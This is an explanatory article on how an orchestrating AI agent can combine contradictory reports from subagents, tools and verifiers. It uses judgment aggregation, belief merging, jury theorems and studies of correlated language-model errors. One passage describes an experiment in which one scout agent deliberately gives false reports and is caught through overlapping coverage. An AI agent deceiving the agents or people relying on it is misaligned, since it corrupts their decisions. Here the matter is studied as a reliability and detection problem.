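# Combining conflicting reports from multiple AI tools and subagents

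## What counts as a conflict between reports?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It carries out a task by calling tools to search the web, read files or run code, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Many systems now put several agents on one task. An orchestrator divides the work and hands parts of it to subagents, which are further model instances, often copies of the same model. It may also call a verifier, a model or program that judges whether another agent's output is correct. The orchestrator must act on all their reports together, even when the reports contradict one another. Courts, committees and database designers faced the same problem long before language models existed, and their cases gave rise to two bodies of formal theory, judgment aggregation and belief merging.

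Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes delegation in automated code review. A programmer proposes a change, and the orchestrator sends one subagent to look for security holes and others to check test coverage, style and fit with the rest of the design. Each subagent works in its own context window (the text available to a model at one time) and returns its findings, which the orchestrator combines into a single review. A verifier usually works in a loop. It accepts a draft or rejects it with feedback, and the drafting agent revises until the verifier accepts or the loop reaches its limit. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, divides tools into lookup tools, which only read; verify tools, which check a condition; and commit tools, which change something in the world, such as by sending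 an email or deleting a file. Contradictions arise in the results of lookup and verify tools and cause harm when the agent then uses a commit tool.

The orchestrator receives far less information than its subagents did. In the software that Anthropic documents, a subagent returns only its final message, without its tool calls or their results, so it may read dozens of files and return one short summary. This keeps the orchestrator's context small, but it also leaves out much of the information needed to judge a disagreement, such as which file the subagent read and when. The orchestrator receives a claim's provenance, meaning the source and evidence it came from, only if the subagent includes it in the final message.

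### The patch example

Suppose an orchestrator asks three reviewers to judge three claims about a software patch: that it fixes the bug (p), that it breaks nothing else (q), and that it should be merged into the main code (r). The project's rule is to merge a patch if and only if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing else, or r ↔ (p ∧ q). The reviewers answer as follows, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

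| | p: fixes the bug | q: breaks nothing else | r: merge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These answers come from the field's best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes. Three judges decide whether a contract forbade an action, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

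The agenda is the fixed list of yes-or-no claims that every source must judge, here p, q and r. A report is the set of answers one reviewer returns, so (1,0,0) means "it fixes the bug, it breaks something else, do not merge it". The profile is the list of all the reports, here ⟨(1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0)⟩. It keeps repetitions so that a merging rule can take account of how many sources back a claim. A fourth reviewer who also returned (1,0,0) would therefore add a fourth entry. The integrity constraint is the condition that the merged result must satisfy, here the project's rule, which allows four of the eight possible combinations of answers: (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). Each reviewer's report satisfies the constraint, but taking the majority answer on each claim separately gives (1,1,0), which violates it.

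*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) applies the same notions to answers that may be numbers or grades as well as yes or no. It also shows what to do when the sources dispute the constraint itself. For example, a reviewer might hold that the patch should go in despite a small regression, because the bug is dangerous. The orchestrator can then add the constraint to the agenda as one more item, and count a set of answers as consistent if it satisfies whichever constraint it includes.

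Reports seldom cover every item. A reviewer who reran only the failing test can confirm p but can't judge q. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an exact way to turn such a partial report into answers: "yes" if the report implies the claim, "no" if it implies the claim's negation, and "undetermined" otherwise. The reviewer's answers are (1,?,?). Under the project's rule, two complete sets of answers remain possible, (1,1,1) and (1,0,0). An orchestrator that recorded each "?" as 0 would wrongly count two votes against the patch.

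A fixed agenda can also miss a conclusion that the reports jointly imply, as in one of their examples, adapted here to debugging. Two subagents report that the fault lies in the parser, the cache, or both. A third reports that if the cache is at fault, so is the parser. The only question on the agenda is whether the parser is at fault. Each subagent has to answer "undetermined", so a vote on their answers doesn't settle the question. But the three reports together imply that the parser is at fault, and the orchestrator would have found this if it had combined the reports before asking the question.

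### Four situations that look like conflict

The simplest conflict is two opposite answers to the same question. Reviewers 1 and 2 disagree about q, so at least one of them is wrong. *AgentAbstain* includes a case where the conflict is between tools. A user asks an agent to write a briefing based on a slide file, which should be the approved 2024 draft of a law. The user also wants the agent to confirm the year against a registry. The file's metadata lists the year as 2024, but the registry lists it as 2025.

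Three or more reports can also conflict when no two of them do. For example, one subagent might report that a service uses version 3 of a library. Another might find in the library's manual that version 3 needs Python 3.12 or later, and a tool might report that the service runs without trouble on Python 3.10. Any two of these reports can be true, but not all three. An orchestrator that only compares pairs of reports will miss this conflict. To find it, the orchestrator has to check all the reports together, along with any relevant background rules.

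Combining reports can also create claims that nobody made. Everaere and colleagues open their chapter with a small example in which one source believes *a* and "if *b* then *c*", a second believes *a* and *b*, and a third believes that *a* is false. The sources conflict only over *a*. If the orchestrator keeps everything else, it must also accept *c*, which none of the three could have inferred alone. This new claim may be a useful discovery, or it may equally be an error that follows from one source's wrong *b* and another's sound conditional, and no subagent has checked it.

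Reports can conflict because they rest on different evidence, which is a cause of conflict rather than a logical form of it. The usual example is a stale tool result. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains an online shop and reads a configuration file in which orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. Asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, based on the old reading still in its context, while a fresh reading of the file gives yes. The paper defines an observation as stale at a given step if it is still in the agent's context but no longer equals what the same read would return at that step. Both readings were correct at the time, but without dates they look like opposite answers to the same question. The remedy is to read the file again rather than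 vote between them.

How often models make this mistake depends on what they know about the change. Liu and colleagues took 40 questions that need facts from several documents, altered a supporting fact in the files, and restored the original as soon as the agent had read the altered text. Without this interference, all three models they tested answered all 40 questions correctly. With it, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24. Telling the agents that the file had been modified raised the counts only to 26, 23 and 31, even though they could have opened the file again. Only a system that corrected the outdated text in the context, or removed it and forced the agent to read the file again, brought all three back to 40. Liu and colleagues designed every task so that the text would go out of date right after the agent read it, so the counts don't estimate how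 often this happens in ordinary work. They do suggest that warning an agent about a change is much less effective than making sure it has the current text.

Evidence can differ even when nothing has changed over time, because each subagent looked at a different part of the world. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listening agent must choose between options it cannot observe, such as two routes. It relies on four scouts, one of which gives false reports at a fixed rate. The listener can catch the false reports only because the scouts' areas partly overlap, so a false report eventually contradicts an honest one. If the areas were separate, the reports would not conflict and the listener would miss the lies. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a separate area will therefore see few conflicts, and it can infer little from their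 absence about whether the reports are true.

The remaining situation is a difference only in wording, which needs no merging rule. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) studied web pages that a search returned for the same question. It counts "Wednesday 10th April 1912" and "April 1912" as the same answer to when the Titanic set sail. One date is more precise, but both can be correct. The paper has a separate category for answers that differ in content but are still compatible. For example, "CI" in police language means "confidential informant" in one source and "circle inspector" in another, and both are right. The annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all of the answers at once, which is a good test for an orchestrator to apply to reports too.

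Summaries make that test harder to apply. The search snippets for a question about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seemed to contradict each other. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, including the founding of company divisions and the first release of a car. Reports can also seem to conflict when a tool resolves a query to the wrong entity and returns, for example, accurate information about another company with the same name. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, lists wrong-entity results, staleness and misconfiguration among the ways a tool's output can mislead.

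Cattan and colleagues labelled 458 questions in this way. The sources showed no conflict for 161 of them and gave different but compatible answers for 115. Another 115 involved opposed opinions or research findings, 62 involved outdated information, and only 5 involved misinformation. The researchers had picked questions likely to produce conflicts, from existing collections, so the shares do not describe the web at large. Even so, the sources did not contradict one another for 276 questions, about 60 per cent. An orchestrator that put every difference between reports to a vote would often be choosing between answers that were all correct.

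### Two aims of merging

If a real conflict remains, the orchestrator needs a clear purpose for the merged result. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* distinguishes two purposes. Under the synthesis view, the merged result should best represent what the sources believe, while under the epistemic view it should be as close as possible to the true state of the world. Most earlier work on belief merging took the synthesis view, so the same rules could be used to merge both beliefs and goals. The epistemic view separates the two because goals can't be checked against facts.

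A standard example about financial advice shows how much the aims can differ. One expert expects four shares all to rise, and an equally reliable one expects them all to fall. One type of merging rule seeks the fairest compromise and returns every outcome in which exactly two shares rise. This is a defensible balance between the experts, since each is right about two shares, but it is an odd forecast if all four shares depend on a single interest-rate decision, because it excludes the only two outcomes that either expert thought possible. For the patch, a synthesis would tell the project's owner how the reviewers divided and on which claims. An orchestrator about to change the main code needs to determine whether the patch fixes the bug, and it uses the reviewers' opinions as evidence of that.

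The type of conflict often determines which aim is appropriate. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral account of the debate when opinions conflict, the recent answer when some information is outdated, and the false source left out when there is misinformation. A faithful account is also useful when the orchestrator doesn't make the final decision. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between agents that read the same evidence as useful information, which a vote or a single combined score removes before anyone acts on it.

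An agent can represent a conflict honestly and still get the facts wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gives agents false results from searches, subagents and code execution, then checks separately whether an agent mentions the contradiction and whether the false content stays in its final answer. Testing for truth also requires an answer key that does not come from the sources. *MemToC* points out that an experimenter who records which source a model followed cannot distinguish useful deference from harmful deference without knowing which source was right.

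### Where the two theories come from

Judgment aggregation began in law. In 1986 Kornhauser and Sager showed that a court of several judges can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it votes on the reasons or on the outcome. Philosophers and political scientists then restated the problem in logic and linked it to social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences or votes become collective decisions. List and Pettit proved the first impossibility theorem for judgments in 2002. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) finds the underlying mathematical problem in other work on lists of yes-or-no evaluations, and illustrates it with the same three lists that the patch reviewers return.

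Belief merging began in computer science in the early 1990s, when researchers wanted to combine databases that were each consistent but contradicted one another. They drew on belief revision, the logic of how one agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Konieczny and Pino Pérez gave belief merging its standard form, which includes integrity constraints, between 1998 and 2002. Judgment aggregation and belief merging take different inputs. In judgment aggregation, every source must answer a given agenda, and usually must answer all of it consistently. Belief merging has no agenda and starts from whatever each source believes. It can even use a source whose beliefs break the constraint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Most subagents return free text about whatever they came across, which is closer to the input of belief merging. A panel of reviewers filling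 in the same form, as in the patch example, fits judgment aggregation.

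## When does a majority vote find the right answer?

In the patch example, two of the three reviewers reported that the patch breaks nothing else, and the third reported that it breaks something. The simplest way for an orchestrator to settle a single claim like this is to accept the majority answer. How far it can trust that answer depends on how often each source is right and how often the sources are wrong together.

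### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the best-known result about majority voting in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, he made two assumptions about voters who face a yes-or-no question. Every voter is right with the same probability *a*, which is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so learning whether one of them is right gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more reliable as the number grows, and the probability that it is right approaches 1. For *n* voters, that probability is

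P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them.

Suppose three sources are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With five sources this rises to 0.837, and with eleven to 0.922. If each source is right less than half the time, every added pair of sources makes the majority less likely to be right.

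These figures are averages over all the ways the sources could vote. Once the orchestrator sees the votes, a unanimous vote of three is right with probability 0.93 and a two-to-one majority with probability 0.70. The dissenting vote cancels one of the other two, so a two-to-one majority is only as reliable as a single source.

### Adding a common cause

Subagents that never see one another's answers can still violate the independence assumption. They may have read the same evidence or learned the same method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such common causes usually make voters' errors coincide. For example, two reviewers who rely on the same wrong code comment will probably make the same mistake about the patch.

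We can see how this affects a vote by changing the example slightly. On 15 per cent of questions, something now misleads all the sources into the same error. On the rest, each source is independently right with probability 0.82. A single source is then right with probability 0.85 × 0.82 = 0.697, so testing the sources one at a time could hardly distinguish this case from the earlier one.

| Number of votes | Independent sources | Sources with a common cause |
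|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.697 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Unlimited | approaches 1 | approaches 0.85 |

The majority can be right only when the common error is absent, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.85, however many votes are added. A panel of three is almost as accurate as three independent votes. The gap grows with the size of the panel, and an orchestrator that collects eleven votes gets about the accuracy of five independent ones.

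In this model, the common cause also makes a unanimous vote less reliable than a split one. A two-to-one vote is right with probability 0.82, because a split can happen only when the common error did not, while a unanimous vote of three is right with probability 0.75. Real panels do not fit this model exactly, since they also agree on easy questions, but their unanimity is still weaker evidence than it looks.

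*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves the general result that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. More jurors can correct one another's misreadings of the evidence, but they can't add to it. Similarly, ten subagents that read the same outdated file give the orchestrator ten interpretations of it, but no newer information.

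Votes based on shared evidence are independent once that evidence is held fixed, but Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more often right than wrong, then fails when the evidence is misleading. In those cases, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore allow voters to be bad at some types of question, as long as they are good at others at least as often and by as much. Under their theorem, large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups", but all voters must still be equally accurate. Adding weaker voters to a strong one can lower the accuracy of the majority, and this happens often in panels of language models.

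### Repeated samples from one model

The easiest way to get more votes is to ask the same model the same question many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary. Choosing the most frequent answer is called self-consistency, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) traces to work by Wang and colleagues in 2023. It uses plurality voting, in which the winning answer needs more votes than any other but doesn't need more than half.

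A plurality vote can find the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. If a model gives the right answer 35 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong options, the right answer will almost certainly win a large enough vote. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, that answer will win instead. Voting over repeated samples finds the model's most common answer, so it removes errors that vary between samples but keeps those the model makes consistently.

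Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the size of these two parts. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to questions whose numerical answers can only be estimated. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's overall bias μ, a part that the model repeats whenever it gets the same question, and a part that varies between samples. The average of N answers then has an expected squared error of

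μ² + A + B/N,

where A is the variance of the repeated part across questions and B is the average variance between samples on one question. More samples shrink only the last term. For the median model, the repeated part made up about 91 per cent of the variance. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

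These were mostly small models estimating quantities. Voting improves accuracy more on tasks where a model's reasoning goes wrong in a different place each time. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 samples per question from a small model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. A vote among all 16 groups was right on 40.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best single group.

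Agents that act rather than answer questions can be just as uniform. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, and 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When asked to create something impressive, over half of the agents built a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light. They ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

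Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context, so agents that match in all three make the same choices. These observations don't measure how often agents are wrong together, because a branch name is not an error. They do show that agreement among many agents can be weak evidence, since 18 identical choices out of a vast number of possible names can come from a single habit of one model. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ.

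### Panels of different models

An orchestrator could instead ask models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. They compared the models in pairs and counted how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. On the first leaderboard this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

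Models with the same developer or the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. On the larger leaderboard, each shared trait raised the rate of agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. Choosing the strongest model from each company therefore doesn't guarantee a varied panel.

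Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a vote. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, close to the 0.41 that the common-cause example above implies. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

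n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2,

where ρ is the average correlation. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent. On two similar datasets the best model beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although picking it out requires knowing some of the right answers. Statistical methods that weight the judges by estimated reliability closed at most 11 per cent of the gap.

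Agreement was still somewhat informative. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when at least one dissented. But their error rate on unanimous items was 9.1 per cent, when it would have been only about 0.02 per cent if they had been independent.

Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and looked at the questions that all of them got wrong. If every model fails on a share β of questions, a method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2 per cent. It was 12.7 per cent on graduate-level science questions without answer options.

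The average correlation between pairs does not determine this ceiling or the accuracy of a vote. For example, three sources might each be wrong on half of all questions, with no correlation between the errors of any two. In one case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest, so the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. In another, none is wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on each of the rest. The majority is then right only 25 per cent of the time, even though at least one source is right on each question. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measures shared errors among models that act as judges, reports a similar case in which the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

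Evidence on whether variety helps is mixed. For two models that each judge whether a false claim is true, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both accept it as

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates on false claims. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, independent models would both accept a false claim 0.5 per cent of the time, but the rate can reach 5 per cent if the better model's errors are all shared. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type it rose from 8.4 to 8.9. The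 correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, so a more varied partner that is also less accurate can cancel the benefit.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* is more favourable to variety. Among the panels it tests, those that mix leading commercial models with open ones give the most independent information and the most accurate majority. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also presents agreement between models as a useful check on reasoning. On 198 science problems, its whole panel agreed on a wrong answer only six times, and the paper counts four of these as genuine shared errors. Each of the four came from a convention or shortcut the models shared, such as reporting an enthalpy of formation per mole. A panel can therefore work well on most questions and still give no warning on the few where a shared convention or shortcut leads all its members to the same wrong answer.

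Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The orchestrator asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this check caught 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both had accepted, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

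### Hard questions or shared mistakes?

Models might fail together only because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this possibility in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, on leaderboard data like that of Kim and colleagues. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to predict each answer from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Any correlation that remains after this prediction is a sign of shared error. When they let difficulty vary between questions, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

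However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulty from the same models' answers. When they fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed barely correlated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other developers, whose answers showed that some of the "hard" questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models. If the models in a group are very similar, their shared mistakes can raise the difficulty estimates instead of showing up as correlation. Jo and colleagues also gave each answer option its own difficulty, so a wrong option that many models choose counts as a hard item. On the leaderboard with the more varied models, they concluded that some shared error remains, because the models cluster by contributor and family rather than by skill in particular subjects. On the other leaderboard, they could not tell which explanation was right.

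Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained 6.8 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges when it was divided into three levels, and 13.5 per cent with ten levels. This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, though the questions people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models.

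An orchestrator that counts votes gets the same wrong majority whatever the cause, but the cause affects what it should do next. A differently trained model may correct a mistake that comes from similar training. If the available evidence is too weak for any model to answer correctly, the orchestrator needs a new test or a better source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, while at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Where only one model was right, it may sometimes have been lucky, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the correct option. But when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the errors are unlikely to be pure guesswork.

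### Delegating votes instead of counting them

A plain count ignores how consistently a model reaches an answer and the reasoning it gives. Sakai and colleagues use both. They take 16 groups of eight samples and give each group one vote. A large share of that vote goes to the group's most common answer if its samples mostly agree, and a small share if they are spread over many answers. The rest goes to other groups with similar written reasoning. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the remainder until all the votes are assigned to answers.

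In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The six had reasoned in much the same way, while the ten had little in common with one another and sent more than half of their delegated votes to the six. The final count was 8.94 to 7.06 for the right answer. If the two sides are uniform, with k groups in the majority and m in the minority out of n, the minority wins exactly when

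n(r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m.

For each group of voters, r is the number of votes the group passes on divided by the number it keeps, and λ is the fraction of the passed votes that go to the other group. The subscript 1 refers to the majority and 2 to the minority. In the philosophy question, the left side is about 5.4 and the right side is 4.

Across all 12,032 questions, delegation was right on 42.2 per cent and the plain vote on 40.7 per cent. On the questions without a lopsided vote, only delegation was right 366 times, and only the plain vote was right 185 times. At least one of the 16 groups had the right answer on 44.7 per cent of all questions, so choosing a correct group whenever there was one would have gained 4 percentage points over the plain vote. Delegation gained 1.5 points, more than a third of that.

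The method checks whether the groups' reasoning is similar, but not whether it is sound. On one engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one. The model was more consistent when it was wrong, so the wrong answer kept more of its votes and won. Sakai and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise such questions without the answer key. They ran all these tests on one model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger model's consistency may be a better or worse guide to whether it is right.

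## Why can voting claim by claim produce a contradiction?

Condorcet's theorem concerns one claim at a time. An orchestrator usually has to settle several claims that depend on one another, and the majority answers may be inconsistent even if each source's own answers are consistent. In the patch example, majority voting on each claim accepts that the patch fixes the bug (p) and breaks nothing else (q) but rejects merging it (r). The project's rule requires only p and q for a merge, so the three majority answers contradict the rule.

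Kornhauser and Sager described this pattern in courts, and Kornhauser later named it the "doctrinal paradox". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces similar problems back to Poisson in 1837. The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem does not depend on legal doctrine and can affect any group that judges connected claims. He called the general problem the "discursive dilemma".

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the purchase only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, even though a majority of two to one accepts each condition. Similarly, if a project has three requirements for a patch, a majority of reviewers could find that the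 patch meets each requirement while every reviewer votes against merging it.

Any two majorities on the same panel share at least one member. If that member is consistent, two claims that each win a majority can't contradict each other. Three majorities need not have any member in common, and in the patch example no reviewer accepts p, accepts q and rejects r. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives the general condition. Majority voting can produce a contradiction when the agenda allows three or more answers that are inconsistent together but consistent if any one of them is removed. It is safe when contradictions only involve two answers, as with "all the tests pass" and "the login test fails".

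If three reviewers each picked one of the four permitted reports at random, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of reports would produce the contradiction. The share would approach a quarter as the panel grew. Reviewers who examine the same patch don't answer at random, so these figures show only that the contradiction can arise without an unusual set of reports.

### The impossibility theorems

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can solve the problem while keeping certain features of majority voting. Such a rule would have to handle any combination of individually consistent reports and return a complete, consistent result that includes whatever its accepted claims imply. It would also have to count all sources equally (anonymity) and settle every claim by the same formula, using only the answers to that claim (systematicity).

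The patch example proves this for three reviewers. The statements "p", "q" and "not r" each have exactly two supporters. A voting rule that treats all reviewers and all statements alike can use only the number of supporters, so it must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three contradicts the project's rule. Accepting none does too, because the voting rule has to accept or reject every claim, so it must reject p and q and accept r. For larger odd panels, List and Pettit add pairs of reviewers who cancel each other out. An even panel can tie on r, and the voting rule must then accept either both r and "not r" or neither.

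*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) proves a theorem with four conditions, none of which requires the orchestrator to use the same formula for every claim.

| Condition | Demand on the orchestrator |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | Return a result for every profile of complete and consistent reports |
| Collective rationality | Answer every claim without breaking the integrity constraint |
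| Independence | Settle each claim using only the sources' answers to that claim |
| Unanimity preservation | Accept any claim that every source accepts |

If the claims on an agenda are connected closely enough, only a dictatorship satisfies all four. A dictatorship is a rule under which one source, fixed in advance, determines the whole result whatever the others report.

The patch example also shows why the conditions clash. Under independence, the orchestrator's answer on a claim depends only on which reviewers accept it. A group is decisive for a claim if the orchestrator accepts the claim when everyone in the group accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Suppose Reviewers 1 and 2 are together decisive for p, and Reviewers 1 and 3 for q. The orchestrator then accepts p and q, so it must also accept r. Only Reviewer 1 accepts r, so Reviewer 1 alone is decisive for r. On a closely connected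 agenda, a group that is decisive for one claim is decisive for all of them, so Reviewer 1 would determine the answer on every claim. In the proof that List sketches for panels of any size, the overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive, and repeating this step leaves a single decisive source.

"Closely enough connected" means that the agenda allows both the kind of three-way contradiction found in the patch example and a chain of implications from every answer to every other, with the help of further answers at each step. The patch agenda fails the second condition because no chain leads from a "no" to a "yes", although a "yes" can lead to a "no" (p together with "not r" implies "not q"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the equivalent court case among the agendas that force a dictatorship, but Dietrich and List's *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* states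 that this agenda lacks the necessary chains.

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, worked out which rules remain if we keep independence and also require that extra support for a claim never count against it. For the patch, the orchestrator can choose a fixed group of reviewers, accept a claim if everyone in the group accepts it, and otherwise answer "no". With all three reviewers in the group, the result is (0,0,0), which is consistent. A strict project might want any reviewer to be able to block a merge, but this rule also makes the orchestrator record that the patch doesn't fix the bug, although two of the three reviewers found that it does.

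Slightly more complicated rules eliminate even this option. Suppose the project merges a patch if it fixes the bug and either breaks nothing else or is urgent. Nehring and Puppe's theorem then implies that only dictatorships satisfy their conditions. The same happens when an orchestrator ranks three or more candidate patches by comparing them in pairs. Three verifiers might rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no patch comes first. Dietrich and List show that such rankings are a special case of their theorem, and use it to derive Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining preferences.

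Copying one source, which this theory calls dictatorship, can be reasonable if that source is much more reliable than the rest. Much of the theory treats dictatorship as a failure of democracy, but an orchestrator doesn't have to give its subagents an equal say. In Kohli's tests, the best single model was about as accurate as the panel of nine. Under a dictatorship, though, the other reports can never correct the chosen source's mistakes. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which an appointed authority decides only when the majority answers contradict one another.

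An orchestrator can merge reports despite the theorems. As Slavkovik points out, the difficulty is that there are many rules for doing so, and they may give different results. Each rule gives up at least one of the theorems' conditions.

### Restricting the reports

Majority voting gives consistent answers if the panel's members can be lined up so that, on every claim, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. List (2002) proved this in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. For example, a lenient reviewer might return (1,1,1), a moderate one (1,0,0) and a strict one (0,0,0). The majority answers then match the moderate reviewer's, so they are consistent.

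The original three reviewers can't form such a line. Reviewer 3 alone rejects p, Reviewer 2 alone rejects q, and Reviewer 1 alone accepts r, so all three would have to stand at the line's two ends.

A weaker condition from List's review gives a simple check for the patch. However many reviewers there are, the majority answers can contradict the project's rule only if each of the reports (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) comes from at least one reviewer.

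The orchestrator still needs another rule for the remaining profiles, since it can't choose what its subagents will find. It could make contradictions rarer by using very similar subagents, but these also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Leaving some claims open

The orchestrator can also leave some claims undecided and accept an answer only if it has more than a simple majority. For the patch, requiring more than two thirds of the votes prevents a contradiction, because any three groups that large share a member, and that member would have to contradict itself by accepting p and q while rejecting r. In general, if the largest set of answers that contradict only when taken together contains k answers, each answer must need more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. A project with five requirements for merging has k = 6, so an answer would need more than five sixths.

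In the patch example, no answer has more than two thirds of the votes, so every claim stays open. The orchestrator can then run another test, but if it has to decide at once, leaving r open has the same effect as refusing the merge. With a larger panel, the orchestrator may also accept two claims but not the obvious conclusion that follows from them. Suppose that six of ten reviewers return (1,1,1), two return (1,0,0) and two return (0,1,0). Eight reviewers accept p and eight accept q, but only six accept r, so the orchestrator accepts both reasons for merging the patch but leaves the merge undecided.

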